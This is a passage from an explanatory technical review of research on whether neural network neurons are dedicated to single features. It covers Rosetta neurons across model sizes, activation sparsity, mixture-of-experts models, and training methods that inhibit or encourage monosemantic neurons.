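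For image models, they used GPT-5.4 to test whether one visual feature explains the pictures that most activate a neuron. As models grew, the share of Rosetta neurons that passed rose, while the share of other neurons that passed fell. To check how well GPT-5.4 understood the neurons, they asked it to predict which of ten new pictures would activate each one. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy makes a trend across many neurons believable, but GPT-5.4's verdict on any single neuron is still unreliable.

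Rosetta neurons in larger language models also responded to more specialised text. The researchers collected the 20 passages that most strongly activated each Rosetta neuron and compared their sources with the overall mix of text. Code and mathematics became more common among these passages as Pythia and Qwen2.5 models grew, while general prose and conversation became less common in Pythia. All the Pythia models trained on the same data, so the larger ones hadn't seen more code. Randomly chosen non-Rosetta neurons showed no comparable shift.

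One neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model illustrates how selective a Rosetta neuron can be. Dravid and colleagues looked for neurons whose most activating passages appeared to be JavaScript, then chose the Rosetta neuron with the strongest response and, in the same way, a non-Rosetta neuron from the same layer. They used each neuron to pick out JavaScript from a collection of functions in six programming languages, ranking the functions by the neuron's average activity and keeping the top 16 million tokens.

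| Method of selection | F1 score for finding JavaScript | GPT-2's perplexity on JavaScript after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Non-Rosetta neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| Correct labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

(Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

The Rosetta neuron selected almost exactly the right functions, and its selection was about as useful for training GPT-2 as the correctly labelled functions. The other neuron responded to web programming more broadly and often selected PHP. This comparison involves only one pair of neurons, and the researchers picked the Rosetta neuron for its strong response. The collection also contained only six programming languages and no ordinary prose, so the test could not show whether the Rosetta neuron responds to other things as well.

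### Reconciling the measurements

Most of the conflict disappears once we separate the number of dedicated neurons, their share of all neurons and their cleanness. The counts of token detectors and Rosetta neurons both rise with model size, which suggests that larger models have more dedicated neurons. The falling scores that Wang and colleagues report come from randomly sampled neurons, so they are more relevant to the share. Cleanness appears to rise among Rosetta neurons but not among the rest.

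We can extend the earlier example of number and share to include dedicated neurons that don't recur across models. Suppose a model with 40,000 neurons has 1,000 Rosetta neurons and a model with 2 million has 10,500, in line with an exponent of 0.6. Suppose also that all Rosetta neurons are dedicated, along with 2% of the other neurons in the small model and 1% in the large one. The number of dedicated neurons then rises from about 1,800 to about 30,000, while their share falls from 4.5% to 1.5%.

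These totals depend heavily on the dedicated neurons that don't recur, whose number can't be inferred from the Rosetta count. In the large model, they outnumber the dedicated Rosetta neurons by almost two to one, even though only 1% of the non-Rosetta neurons are dedicated. They could exist because one model happened to learn a feature that the other missed, or because the two models divided a topic differently.

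Matching can also miss duplicates, because each neuron can have only one partner. If one model has five nearly identical French neurons and the other has one, the method finds at most one match. If larger models have more duplicates, or split features in ways that differ between models, the Rosetta count will increasingly understate the number of dedicated neurons. But a Rosetta neuron isn't necessarily dedicated, since two models could learn the same mixture of features.

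Because of these gaps, we can be less sure that the share of dedicated neurons falls than that their number rises. For the number to fall in the example, the small model would need more than 9,500 dedicated neurons outside the Rosetta group, almost a quarter of the total there, and the large model would need to have almost none, which seems very unlikely. For the share to stay constant, dedicated neurons would have to become more common among non-Rosetta neurons as models grow. They became less common in the image models that Dravid and colleagues tested, but for language models the only evidence is the indirect measure based on output tokens.

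Whether the trend continues in current frontier models is also uncertain. The largest model in these comparisons has 66 billion parameters, and the largest in the Rosetta measurements has about 30 billion. Dravid and colleagues used only language models that had not gone through post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If the same power law held up to 20 million neurons, ten times the size of the largest networks they measured, an exponent of 0.6 would give four times as many Rosetta neurons as in those networks, but their share of all neurons would be 40% of what it was there.

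But the power law doesn't hold for every kind of training. The number of Rosetta neurons rose steadily with size in the image model DINOv2, but not in its successor, DINOv3. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps some internal statistics close to their values earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are divided among neurons. Frontier language models are also built and trained differently from the models in their study, so size alone isn't enough to predict how many dedicated neurons a frontier model has.

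## What sparse activation says about dedicated neurons

The monosemanticity score that Wang and colleagues used mostly measures how rarely a neuron is active. Other researchers have measured activity directly, and some found that larger language models use a smaller share of their neurons on each input. This doesn't show that the neurons have become more specialised, because a neuron can be rarely active and still respond to many unrelated things.

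### Four kinds of sparsity

Researchers use "sparse" for at least four properties of a network or its data.

| What is sparse | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Each feature is absent from most inputs | Few texts mention a particular village |
| Neuron activity | Most neurons are silent, or nearly so, on a given input | 3% of a layer's neurons have nonzero values |
| Routing | The network runs only some of its blocks on each token | A layer runs 8 of its 128 blocks |
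| Weights | Most connections between neurons are zero | Each neuron reads only a few of its inputs |

The sparsity of a network's weights, neuron activity or features can change without the others changing. Some researchers impose sparse weights during training to make circuits easier to understand, but the resulting network may still have neurons that are active on every token. In the toy models of superposition, researchers varied the sparsity of the features. The measurements across model sizes are of neuron activity, because nobody has the full list of a language model's features needed to calculate how rare they are.

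### How activity changes with size

Early measurements used networks with ReLU neurons, which often output exactly zero, so researchers could count the nonzero values. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reports that on average 3.0% of the values were nonzero in Google's T5-Base language model and 6.3% in an image model. Larger transformers, with more and wider layers, had a lower percentage.

The number of active neurons can rise even as the active share falls. If a layer grows from 10,000 neurons to 40,000 and the active share falls from 6% to 3%, the number of active neurons on each token doubles, from 600 to 1,200.

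Most current language models use smoother activation functions, such as SiLU, that almost never output exactly zero. Researchers therefore need a rule for deciding which neurons contribute too little to count. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) skip the neurons with the smallest outputs in each layer and raise the cutoff until the model's perplexity is 1% higher. They define sparsity as the share of neurons skipped at that point. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, they found 61% fewer active neurons with this rule than by counting every nonzero output.

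They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and followed their activity during training. In ReLU models, the share of active neurons fell as the models saw more data. In SiLU models it rose, so more training made them less sparse. Both trends levelled off, and Luo and colleagues fitted curves to estimate where each would end with unlimited data. For SiLU models, for example, the active share after D tokens was

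A(D) = A₀ − c/D^α

where A₀ is the limit and c and α are positive constants. The limit hardly depended on the size of the model. A larger ReLU model, with 2.4 billion parameters and almost 800 billion tokens of training, reached a sparsity of 93.52%, close to the limits of the smaller ones.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, found a clearer effect of size. They took existing Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5 models and set the weakest activations in each layer to zero. They then measured the highest sparsity at which a model kept at least 99% of its accuracy, averaged over a set of question-answering and language tests. This critical sparsity tended to rise with model size.

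| Models | Which neurons count as silent | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| T5 and other ReLU transformers | Those with a value of zero | Larger models are sparser |
| 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, ReLU and SiLU | Those that can be skipped with a 1% rise in perplexity | The limit barely changes |
| Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Those that can be silenced with a 1% loss of accuracy | Larger models can lose more neurons |

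These results needn't conflict, partly because a 1% loss of accuracy can allow much more silencing than a 1% rise in perplexity. When Luo and colleagues let perplexity rise by 10%, the average score on commonsense tests fell from 54.8 to 54.3, a loss of less than 1%, though reading comprehension fell by almost 9%. Larger models may also tolerate more silencing. Szatkowski and colleagues found that models generally tolerate the most silencing on the tests where they do best, and if a larger model scores the right answer far above the others, it can lose more neurons before its answer changes.

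The share of active neurons also depends on a model's shape. In small ReLU models, Luo and colleagues found that it rose with the ratio of width to depth up to a point, then levelled off. They kept this ratio similar when they compared models of different sizes, but developers often let it vary within a model family. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute some irregularities in their trends, particularly in Qwen, to uneven changes in depth and width.

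Training time could also produce a trend, because smaller models approached their limits much faster. Activity in SiLU models rises towards the limit, so a large model that stopped training early could look sparser than a small one even if both were heading for the same value. This wouldn't explain the T5 result, since activity in ReLU models falls towards the limit.

Szatkowski and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the activity, an estimate of how many dimensions it occupies. Relative to the width of the layer, effective rank was lower in larger models. The number of dimensions can grow while its ratio to the width falls, so this result is compatible with the idea that capable networks need high-dimensional populations. Effective rank also stays the same when the neuron axes are rotated, so it can't be used to determine whether features have their own neurons.

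### Ten rare features in one neuron

Suppose a neuron responds to ten unrelated features, each present on 0.5% of tokens. The neuron is active on about 5% of tokens if the features occur independently or never occur together. It is sparse by any of the measures above, yet highly polysemantic. Now suppose 40% of a model's text is in English and another neuron is active on exactly those tokens. The second neuron is active about eight times as often as the first, but it is dedicated to one feature.

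Sparse activation limits how many neurons can be dedicated to very common features, but not how many rare features a single neuron can respond to. If the average neuron is active on 3% of tokens, at most 7.5% of neurons can be active on 40% of tokens or more, so dedicated detectors for features that common must be a small minority.

The same problem affects comparisons between models of different sizes. In the table, each feature activates one neuron, and a small network could grow into either of two large ones.

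| Network | Neurons | Features | Tokens with each feature | Neurons active on a token | Features per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Large, dedicated | 100,000 | 100,000 | 2% | about 2% | 1 |
| Large, shared | 100,000 | 400,000 | 0.5% | about 2% | 4 |

Activity becomes sparser by the same amount in both large networks, even though every neuron is still dedicated in one and none is in the other.

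The theory of superposition gives a reason to expect features to share neurons. According to the loss formulas for the two-feature example, letting two equally important features share a dimension produces about 5% as much error as dropping one of them if each appears in 5% of inputs, but only 0.5% as much if each appears in 0.5% of inputs. If larger models have sparser activity because they have learned rarer features, then the same change that makes their neurons activate less often also makes sharing less harmful.

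Activity can also become sparser because neurons specialise. If the neuron with ten features gave way to ten neurons with one feature each, every new neuron would be active on 0.5% of tokens instead of 5%. Activity would become sparser, as before, but the share of dedicated neurons would rise. Luo and colleagues interpret the similar limits in their models as evidence that neurons specialise in a similar pattern at every size. That may be right, but the limits measure only how many neurons are needed to process a token.

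Nor does training a network to be less active guarantee specialised neurons, as the linear networks of Whittington and colleagues showed.

### Models that run only some of their neurons

In a mixture-of-experts model, several smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, replace each ordinary feed-forward layer. A small router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones run. Mixtral-8x7B runs 2 of the 8 experts in each layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128. Models without experts are called dense.

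Elhage and colleagues expected such models to have less superposition, for a reason that Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) restate in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. A dense layer computes every neuron, including the silent ones, so giving each of ten rare features its own neuron takes ten times as much computation as letting them share one. If a network could run only the neurons whose features are present, ten dedicated neurons that each respond to 0.5% of tokens would average 0.05 neuron computations per token, compared with one for a shared neuron that always runs. Sharing would then no longer save computation, although dedicated neurons would still take more memory.

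Real routers are much cruder than this. They choose whole experts, each with 768 neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 14,336 in Mixtral, and every neuron in a chosen expert runs. So training still favors sharing neurons among features within an expert.

To test the prediction, Chaudhari and colleagues adapted the toy models of superposition. Their networks had to compress 100 equally important features into 20 dimensions and recover them. One network was dense and used all 20 dimensions for every input. The others divided the dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts and ran about a quarter or a fifth of them at a time. As features became rarer, the dense network stored more features per dimension. The networks with experts stored fewer than the dense network, and the number fell towards one per dimension as the number of experts grew.

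However, the dense network recovered the features more accurately at every level of rarity. Its advantage shrank as the number of experts grew. Every network had the same total number of dimensions, so the dense network also did more computation on each input.

In many experts, features still shared most of the dimensions. Another experiment trained 100 networks from ordinary random starting weights, each with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature free of superposition, 387 represented one, and 152 represented more than one. When features differed in importance, the ones each expert represented cleanly were the most important of those the router initially sent to it. This fits the theory that important features get priority for whole dimensions, but it doesn't show that they get whole neurons. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic"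 to mean only that there is less superposition.

Small language models also provide some evidence. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, each with five layers, on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. They then trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activity of two models from one set of latents. It assigned 3,226 latents mainly to the dense model, 910 mainly to the mixture-of-experts model, and 18,940 to both.

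They interpret this as more focused representations in the mixture-of-experts model. But the model could also have fewer latents of its own because it represents fewer things. The crosscoder reconstructed the layer's outputs, not its neurons, so it can't show whether any latent had a dedicated neuron. Crosscoders can also create differences that aren't in the models. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with known features. Latents exclusive to one model were active unusually often when the crosscoder had too few latents, but not when it had plenty. The latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model were also active more often than the shared ones.

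### Searching for neurons inside experts

The most direct evidence about neurons comes from Herbst, Wermter and Lee's *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026). They searched six dense and six mixture-of-experts models for neurons that detect any of 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX commands and kinds of computer code. Like Gurnee and colleagues, they trained classifiers that could use only a few neurons. For each concept, they reported the score of the best layer in a dense model or the best expert in a mixture-of-experts model.

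Classifiers that used a single neuron often had nearly perfect F1 scores in the mixture-of-experts models but did much worse in the dense models. The gap narrowed as the classifiers used more neurons. OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion per token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B. Models that ran a smaller share of their experts also did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, runs a smaller share than Mixtral and outperformed it. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing, more than size, makes neurons less polysemantic.

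But sparser routing also gave the single-neuron test more chances to succeed. For each concept, the test picks one candidate neuron from every layer of a dense model, or from every expert of a mixture-of-experts model, and keeps the best.

| Model | Experts run per token | Candidates per concept | Total neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dense | 32 | 0.35 million |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 3.7 million |
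| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 1.0 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6% | 6,144 | 4.7 million |

Although OLMoE and OLMo-7B have similar numbers of parameters, OLMoE has three times as many neurons and 32 times as many candidates. The best of 1,024 scores tends to be higher than the best of 32 even if the typical neuron is no cleaner. So the result is good evidence that mixture-of-experts models contain at least one clean neuron for many concepts, but weak evidence that a larger share of their neurons are dedicated.

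The scoring may also have favoured experts. Herbst and colleagues began with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. If 90% of those tokens contain the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" has an F1 score of 0.95, even if the neuron is useless. Choosing the best expert by F1 score favours such cases.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem, because it averages the accuracy on positive and negative examples and gives the same classifier 0.5. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) used it in a similar study of 20 user preferences, such as whether a reply should be formal or casual. Mixture-of-experts models again beat dense models that use a similar number of parameters per token, and the gap remained wide with one neuron. So an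 unbalanced mix of tokens probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. But this study also reported only the best expert, so the difference in the number of candidates could still explain some of it.

Testing a neuron only on the tokens that reach its expert can make the feature it detects look broader than it is. Suppose the router sends an expert a tenth of all French text, and one of the expert's neurons detects that text perfectly. The neuron scores 1 within the expert but only 0.18 as a detector of all French text. It may still be dedicated, since it responds to nothing else, but it detects a narrower feature than "French".

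### Unrelated subjects in one expert

Herbst and colleagues also argue that whole experts serve coherent functions. They had a language model write a one-sentence description of each expert from the passages to which it contributed most. For example, one expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX. When another model used the descriptions to distinguish each expert's passages from other experts' passages, most descriptions scored above 0.8.

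Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reached a different conclusion. For each expert in a late layer of OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, they found the 20 sparse autoencoder latents that best predicted whether the router would choose it. They then sorted descriptions of all the latents into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with one subject should draw its latents from one group, while 20 latents chosen at random would cover about 16.6 groups. The average was 10.8 in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, so the experts were more coherent than chance but far from having a single subject. One expert, for example, handled C preprocessor instructions as well as herbs and spices.

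The disagreement comes partly from how the two studies test a description. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative passages and took the positive ones from the passages to which the expert contributed most. Lasy and colleagues used ordinary passages, 15% of them positive, and required a closer match to the description. Under these conditions, descriptions written by the earlier method scored 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE, where always answering "yes" would score 0.26. An expert may therefore have one clear function in the passages to which it contributes most and many other functions in the rest.

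Lasy and colleagues explain this in much the same way that Elhage and colleagues explain polysemantic neurons. Code and recipes rarely appear together, so one expert can handle both with little interference. Developers also usually train routers to spread tokens evenly over the experts, so when a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, each subject has to go to several experts.

A mixed expert needn't contain mixed neurons, since an expert with a thousand neurons could have some for code and others for herbs. But the finding removes one reason to expect dedicated neurons. If the router sent each expert only one kind of text, the expert's neurons would have few unrelated features to combine, whereas neurons in an expert that receives both code and recipes could combine features of the two.

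### Measuring activity and dedication together

To test whether sparser activity means more dedicated neurons, researchers could record how often each neuron is active and what share of that activity comes from its main feature. The neuron with ten equally common features would be active as often as a neuron dedicated to one feature that appears on 5% of tokens, but the main feature would account for about 10% of the first neuron's activity and 100% of the second's.

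The sample would have to include weak responses as well as strong ones, because a neuron may respond most strongly to one feature and weakly to many others. Discarding weak responses, as the recent sparsity measures do, would make such a neuron look closer to monosemantic than it is. Researchers would also need a way to identify features. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet reported how many features can be recovered per dimension in a trained network, given a specific list of features and level of accuracy. Until someone has such a list, researchers could use a language model to check whether a single description covers a random sample of a neuron's active tokens.

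Luo and colleagues trained ReLU and SiLU models that performed about equally well at the same size, but the ReLU models were always sparser. With more training data, the ReLU models became sparser and the SiLU models less sparse. Comparing their neurons could test whether sparser models have more dedicated neurons. If they do, ReLU neurons should draw more of their activity from one feature than SiLU neurons do, and the difference should grow during training. A fair test for mixture-of-experts models would compare randomly chosen neurons, rather than the best ones, in dense and sparse models with the same total number of neurons.

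## Whether adding or removing dedicated neurons changes performance

Large language models differ from small ones in many ways, so we can't tell from a falling share of dedicated neurons whether mixing makes a model more capable. A better test is to change how dedicated the neurons are and keep the rest of the training the same. Some researchers who have tried this report gains from inhibiting dedicated neurons, and others from encouraging them.

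### Inhibiting neurons with high scores

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that a decline in monosemantic neurons improves performance, and they first tested this by fine-tuning existing models. They identified the neuron in a layer with the highest monosemanticity score, which measures how far a neuron's value is from its average relative to its usual variation. They then replaced that neuron's value with its average, so that later layers had to get their information from other neurons.

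The way a neuron's value is replaced with its average affects what the neuron learns. Suppose a neuron's average value is 2, its value on a French text is 10, and the higher value would have helped the model. The later layers receive 2, so the next training step pushes that number up toward 3.

| How the method produces the 2 | The neuron's own value after the step |
|---|---|
| Uses a constant 2 | 10 |
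| Subtracts a constant 8 from the neuron's value | 11 |
| Subtracts the neuron's value from a constant 12 | 9 |

The first method does not train the neuron, and the second makes its activation more extreme. Wang and colleagues used the third, which they call reverse deactivation, because it moves the activation towards its average.

The gains were small. The language model BERT improved from 79.6 to 80.2 on GLUE, a collection of language tests, and to 80.5 when the researchers searched 25 combinations of settings. More than three-quarters of the first gain came from two of the nine scores. The 79.6 is BERT's published result, not a new run, so variation between training runs may explain part of the difference. An image classifier's accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points in the two smaller of three model sizes and did not rise in the largest.

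Fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, so Wang and colleagues later applied the idea while training Pythia models from scratch. They replaced reverse deactivation with a penalty. For the highest 2% of scores in each of two middle blocks, they added

log (z − mean)²

to the loss, where z is the value with the high score. This pulls extreme values towards their averages. They trained each model for a tenth of Pythia's usual number of steps and compared it with a plain model and with one trained using dropout, which randomly silenced 20% of values. The table gives the change in average accuracy on three question-answering tests, relative to the plain model. "Five-shot" means that the prompt included five worked examples.

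| Parameters | Dropout, zero-shot | Penalty, zero-shot | Dropout, five-shot | Penalty, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | −0.4% | +2.3% | +0.4% | +4.7% |
| 410 million | +1.7% | +1.7% | −0.2% | +1.3% |
| 2.8 billion | +0.8% | +1.9% | +0.2% | +1.0% |

The penalty beat dropout in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth. Its average gain was about 2%, or one percentage point. But the result depended on the settings. Penalising the top 3% of scores instead of the top 2% turned the 410-million-parameter model's five-shot gain into a 0.5% loss.

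The choice of tests matters too. On ARC-Challenge, one of the three, every model behind the table's figures, including the plain ones, scored below the 25% expected from guessing, since most questions have four possible answers. On ARC-Easy, where all the models did much better than guessing, the penalty lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons, by up to 1.8 percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggest that monosemantic neurons act like rote memory, which helps with easy questions and hurts with hard ones. The ARC-Easy results fit the claim about easy questions, but the below-chance scores on ARC-Challenge are poor evidence for the claim about hard ones.

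### Whether inhibition makes neurons less dedicated

The penalty lowered the highest monosemanticity scores, especially in the larger models. But a neuron that rarely activates can score as high as a dedicated one even if it responds to both lipstick and wild boars, so the penalty doesn't distinguish between them. The researchers also applied the penalty to the vector that leaves each block rather than to the feed-forward neurons inside it, and there is less reason to expect features to line up with that vector's coordinates.

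The fine-tuning experiments also give reason to doubt that lower monosemanticity caused the gains. Wang and colleagues measured how much a single update changed the monosemanticity score in the largest image classifier. The score fell by 0.013% with reverse deactivation and by 0.003% with no intervention, but it rose by 0.044% with the method that subtracts a constant from the neuron's value. Yet that method's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of reverse deactivation's in all three sizes of the classifier. If lower monosemanticity were the cause, a method that raised the score should not have done almost as well.

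Wang and colleagues report that using reverse deactivation in pretraining cut average accuracy by 3.5% to 16%, depending on the model and the prompt. They explain that the method assumes a neuron's extreme value is useful, but early in training that value may be a mistake.

Ordinary regularisation could explain the gains more simply. A model that can't rely on a few extreme values has to draw on more of its values, which may help it with new inputs whether or not the extreme ones came from dedicated neurons. Dropout is only a partial control, because it sets values to zero at random instead of targeting the extreme ones. A better control would penalise equally extreme values from neurons known to be polysemantic.

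### Class-selective units in image networks

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) deleted units from trained image classifiers. They found that a unit's selectivity for one class of image poorly predicted how much deleting it reduced performance. Networks that generalised well also depended less on any single unit.

Deleting a unit after training shows how much the finished network relies on it, but a different network might have learned to do without it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss. They measured it with the index

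(highest class average − average for other classes) / (highest class average + average for other classes)

which is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all of them. Reducing selectivity raised one network's accuracy by over 2%. In another network, they could reduce it by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

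These experiments manipulated selectivity for the network's output classes, but a neuron can be dedicated to a feature that many classes share. A neuron that detects fur perfectly might respond to 400 of 1,000 classes, giving it a selectivity index of about 0.43. Pushing its index towards 1 would replace a useful fur detector with a detector for one kind of animal. The results therefore show that forcing neurons to specialise in output classes is harmful, but they don't show that dedicated neurons are harmful in general.

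### Making responses to different inputs less alike

In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue against inhibiting dedicated neurons. They first dispute the trend between model size and monosemanticity. They estimated monosemanticity from neurons' input weights and biases, and found that the two largest GPT-2 models looked more monosemantic than the medium one, while the still larger GPT-Neo looked less so.

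Yan and colleagues then studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. DPO made the model's activity less similar across different inputs. They treat this decorrelation as a stand-in for monosemanticity, and they strengthened it by penalising similarity in one block during training. They tested the method on three Llama models and three datasets, which covered toxic text, unhelpful thoughts and sycophancy, and used GPT-3.5 to judge the replies.

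The added penalty beat plain DPO in all nine comparisons, raising the average share of acceptable replies from 46% to 54%. A penalty on total activity, which should make activity sparser, reached only 47%.

But decorrelation doesn't show that neurons are dedicated. In the earlier example, the responses to the French-only and medical-only texts were perpendicular, with zero similarity, both before and after the 45-degree turn, but the turn reduced the number of dedicated neurons from two to none.

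Yan and colleagues offer some evidence about individual coordinates. In the last layer of a model trained on toxic text, the most prominent coordinate was associated with words such as "killed", "attacked" and "injured". But they don't compare the share of such coordinates with the share in a model trained by plain DPO. They attribute the better replies to decorrelation, which they say stops the model from overfitting a small set of preferences. This is again a regularisation effect, so the performance results from this experiment and the inhibition experiments could both be correct without showing what dedicated neurons do.

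### Making neurons compete

In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic tried to encourage dedicated neurons by changing a language model's activation function. The new function multiplies each neuron's input by its share of a softmax over the whole layer, which favours the largest values:

output = x × softmax(x)

Suppose a layer has four neurons. A feature that gives one of them an input of 5 and the others 0 produces an output of about 4.9. A feature of the same overall strength that gives every neuron 2.5 produces only 0.625 from each, so its overall strength falls from 5 to 1.25. The function therefore largely preserves features that have their own neurons and weakens those spread over several.

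When Elhage and colleagues changed the activation function in their models, the proportion of neurons that people could readily interpret rose from about 35% to 60%, with little effect on performance. However, the models performed well only with an extra normalisation step after the activation function. Normalisation can enlarge small values again, so a feature spread thinly over many neurons can still reach later layers. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the change made some features easier to see but hid others more deeply. The models may have kept their performance because they still used superposition.

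### Training with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also limit neurons' connections instead of changing their activity. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and their sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. With so few connections, a model has less scope to spread one concept over many neurons. The researchers also forced about three-quarters of the activations to be zero.

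The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while the rest of the network was held at its average activity. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest intact severely harmed performance on its task.

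The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Even in this circuit, not every part was dedicated to one function. Its neurons and attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they may also have other functions. Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on ordinary training data and found that only some were exactly monosemantic. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also did other things, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful, or that their models were still too narrow.

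The cost depended on which quantity they held constant:

- With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but raised the loss.
- With the number of nonzero weights fixed, a wider model had both smaller circuits and a lower loss.

In the second case each neuron has fewer connections, but the model has more neurons and more freedom in where training puts the nonzero weights. If there are ten times as many possible positions, the choice of position for each weight carries about 3.3 more bits of information. Two models with the same number of nonzero weights therefore aren't equal in every respect.

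*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the finding to single weights. In a dense model, the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. The study found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models it tested, including Pythia-70M.

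Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as dense models of similar ability. They also found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their results therefore don't establish that a frontier model could have such simple circuits, even if a developer were willing to use that much computation.

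### Splitting neurons without adding weights

*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether extra neurons help when the number of nonzero weights stays the same. The researchers replaced each neuron in a small network with two or more new ones and divided the original neuron's inputs among them. This added output weights, so they removed the smallest weights to restore the original number.

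The researchers' clearest example has 32 yes-or-no inputs in eight groups of four. The network must answer "yes" if all four inputs in at least one group are "yes". A network with eight neurons got 78.7% of the test cases right. When they split each neuron in two and kept the inputs of each group together, accuracy rose to 99.4%. A random split raised it to only 88.7%.

The random split did worse because, although it reduced interference by separating unrelated groups, it also broke up many of the groups the network needs. When a neuron's 32 inputs are split randomly into two halves, all four members of a given group have only about a 10% chance of landing in the same half. Over eight neurons, there is a 43% chance that no new neuron receives the whole group. The two split networks had the same number of neurons and nonzero weights, so the difference in their performance came from which inputs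 each neuron received.

Kong and colleagues also measured the capacity the features received, using Scherlis and colleagues' definition. In networks that began with eight neurons and had 32 inputs, total capacity rose from 3.9 to 7.0 with the informed split and to 6.8 with the random one. The number of neurons had at least doubled, so capacity per neuron didn't rise. This measure therefore doesn't show that the average neuron became more dedicated.

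In image classification nobody knows the correct groups, so the researchers estimated them from patterns in the weights. The table shows accuracy on images from 100 classes, using inputs from CLIP, a pretrained model. In the last column, the new neurons could share inputs.

| Neurons before splitting | No split | Estimated groups | Random split | Random, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 50.8% | 51.3% | 51.0% |
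| 8 | 57.8% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 64.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.0% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.3% | 79.1% |

Random splits did as well as informed ones, but not in every network. In one that learned from raw images, splitting eight neurons by estimated groups gave 42.3% accuracy, while splitting them at random gave 14.9%. The gains from splitting almost disappeared in wider networks. They shrank less when the number of classes grew along with the width, which fits the idea that extra neurons help most when a network has too few for its features.

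Kong and colleagues attribute the gains to less interference between features and emphasise that overlapping inputs did worse than separate ones. But in the narrowest networks, overlapping inputs produced most or all of the gain. Another possible explanation is higher dimensionality. A layer of four neurons has at most four dimensions for telling 100 classes apart, however dedicated those neurons are, and splitting them raises that limit. The neuroscientists' argument for high-dimensional populations therefore also implies that random splits should improve performance, whether the new neurons are dedicated or mixed.

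Regularisation is a less likely explanation because when the researchers randomly removed weights during training but used all of them in testing, accuracy was lower than the original network's at every width. None of these experiments involved splitting neurons inside a transformer, so we don't know how much a language model would gain.

### Which budget makes dedication expensive

The studies seem to disagree about whether dedicated neurons help or hurt, partly because they held different things constant.

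| Study | Held fixed | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, pretraining | Width, weights and training steps | Fewer extreme values | Small gains on three tests, losses on ARC-Easy |
| Leavitt and Morcos | Width and weights | More class selectivity | Lower accuracy |
| Yan and colleagues | Width and weights | Less similar activity | Better replies |
| Gao and colleagues | Total weights, including zeros | More zero weights | Simpler circuits, higher loss |
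| Gao and colleagues | Nonzero weights | Wider network | Simpler circuits, lower loss |
| Kong and colleagues | Nonzero weights | More neurons | Higher accuracy, mainly in narrow networks |

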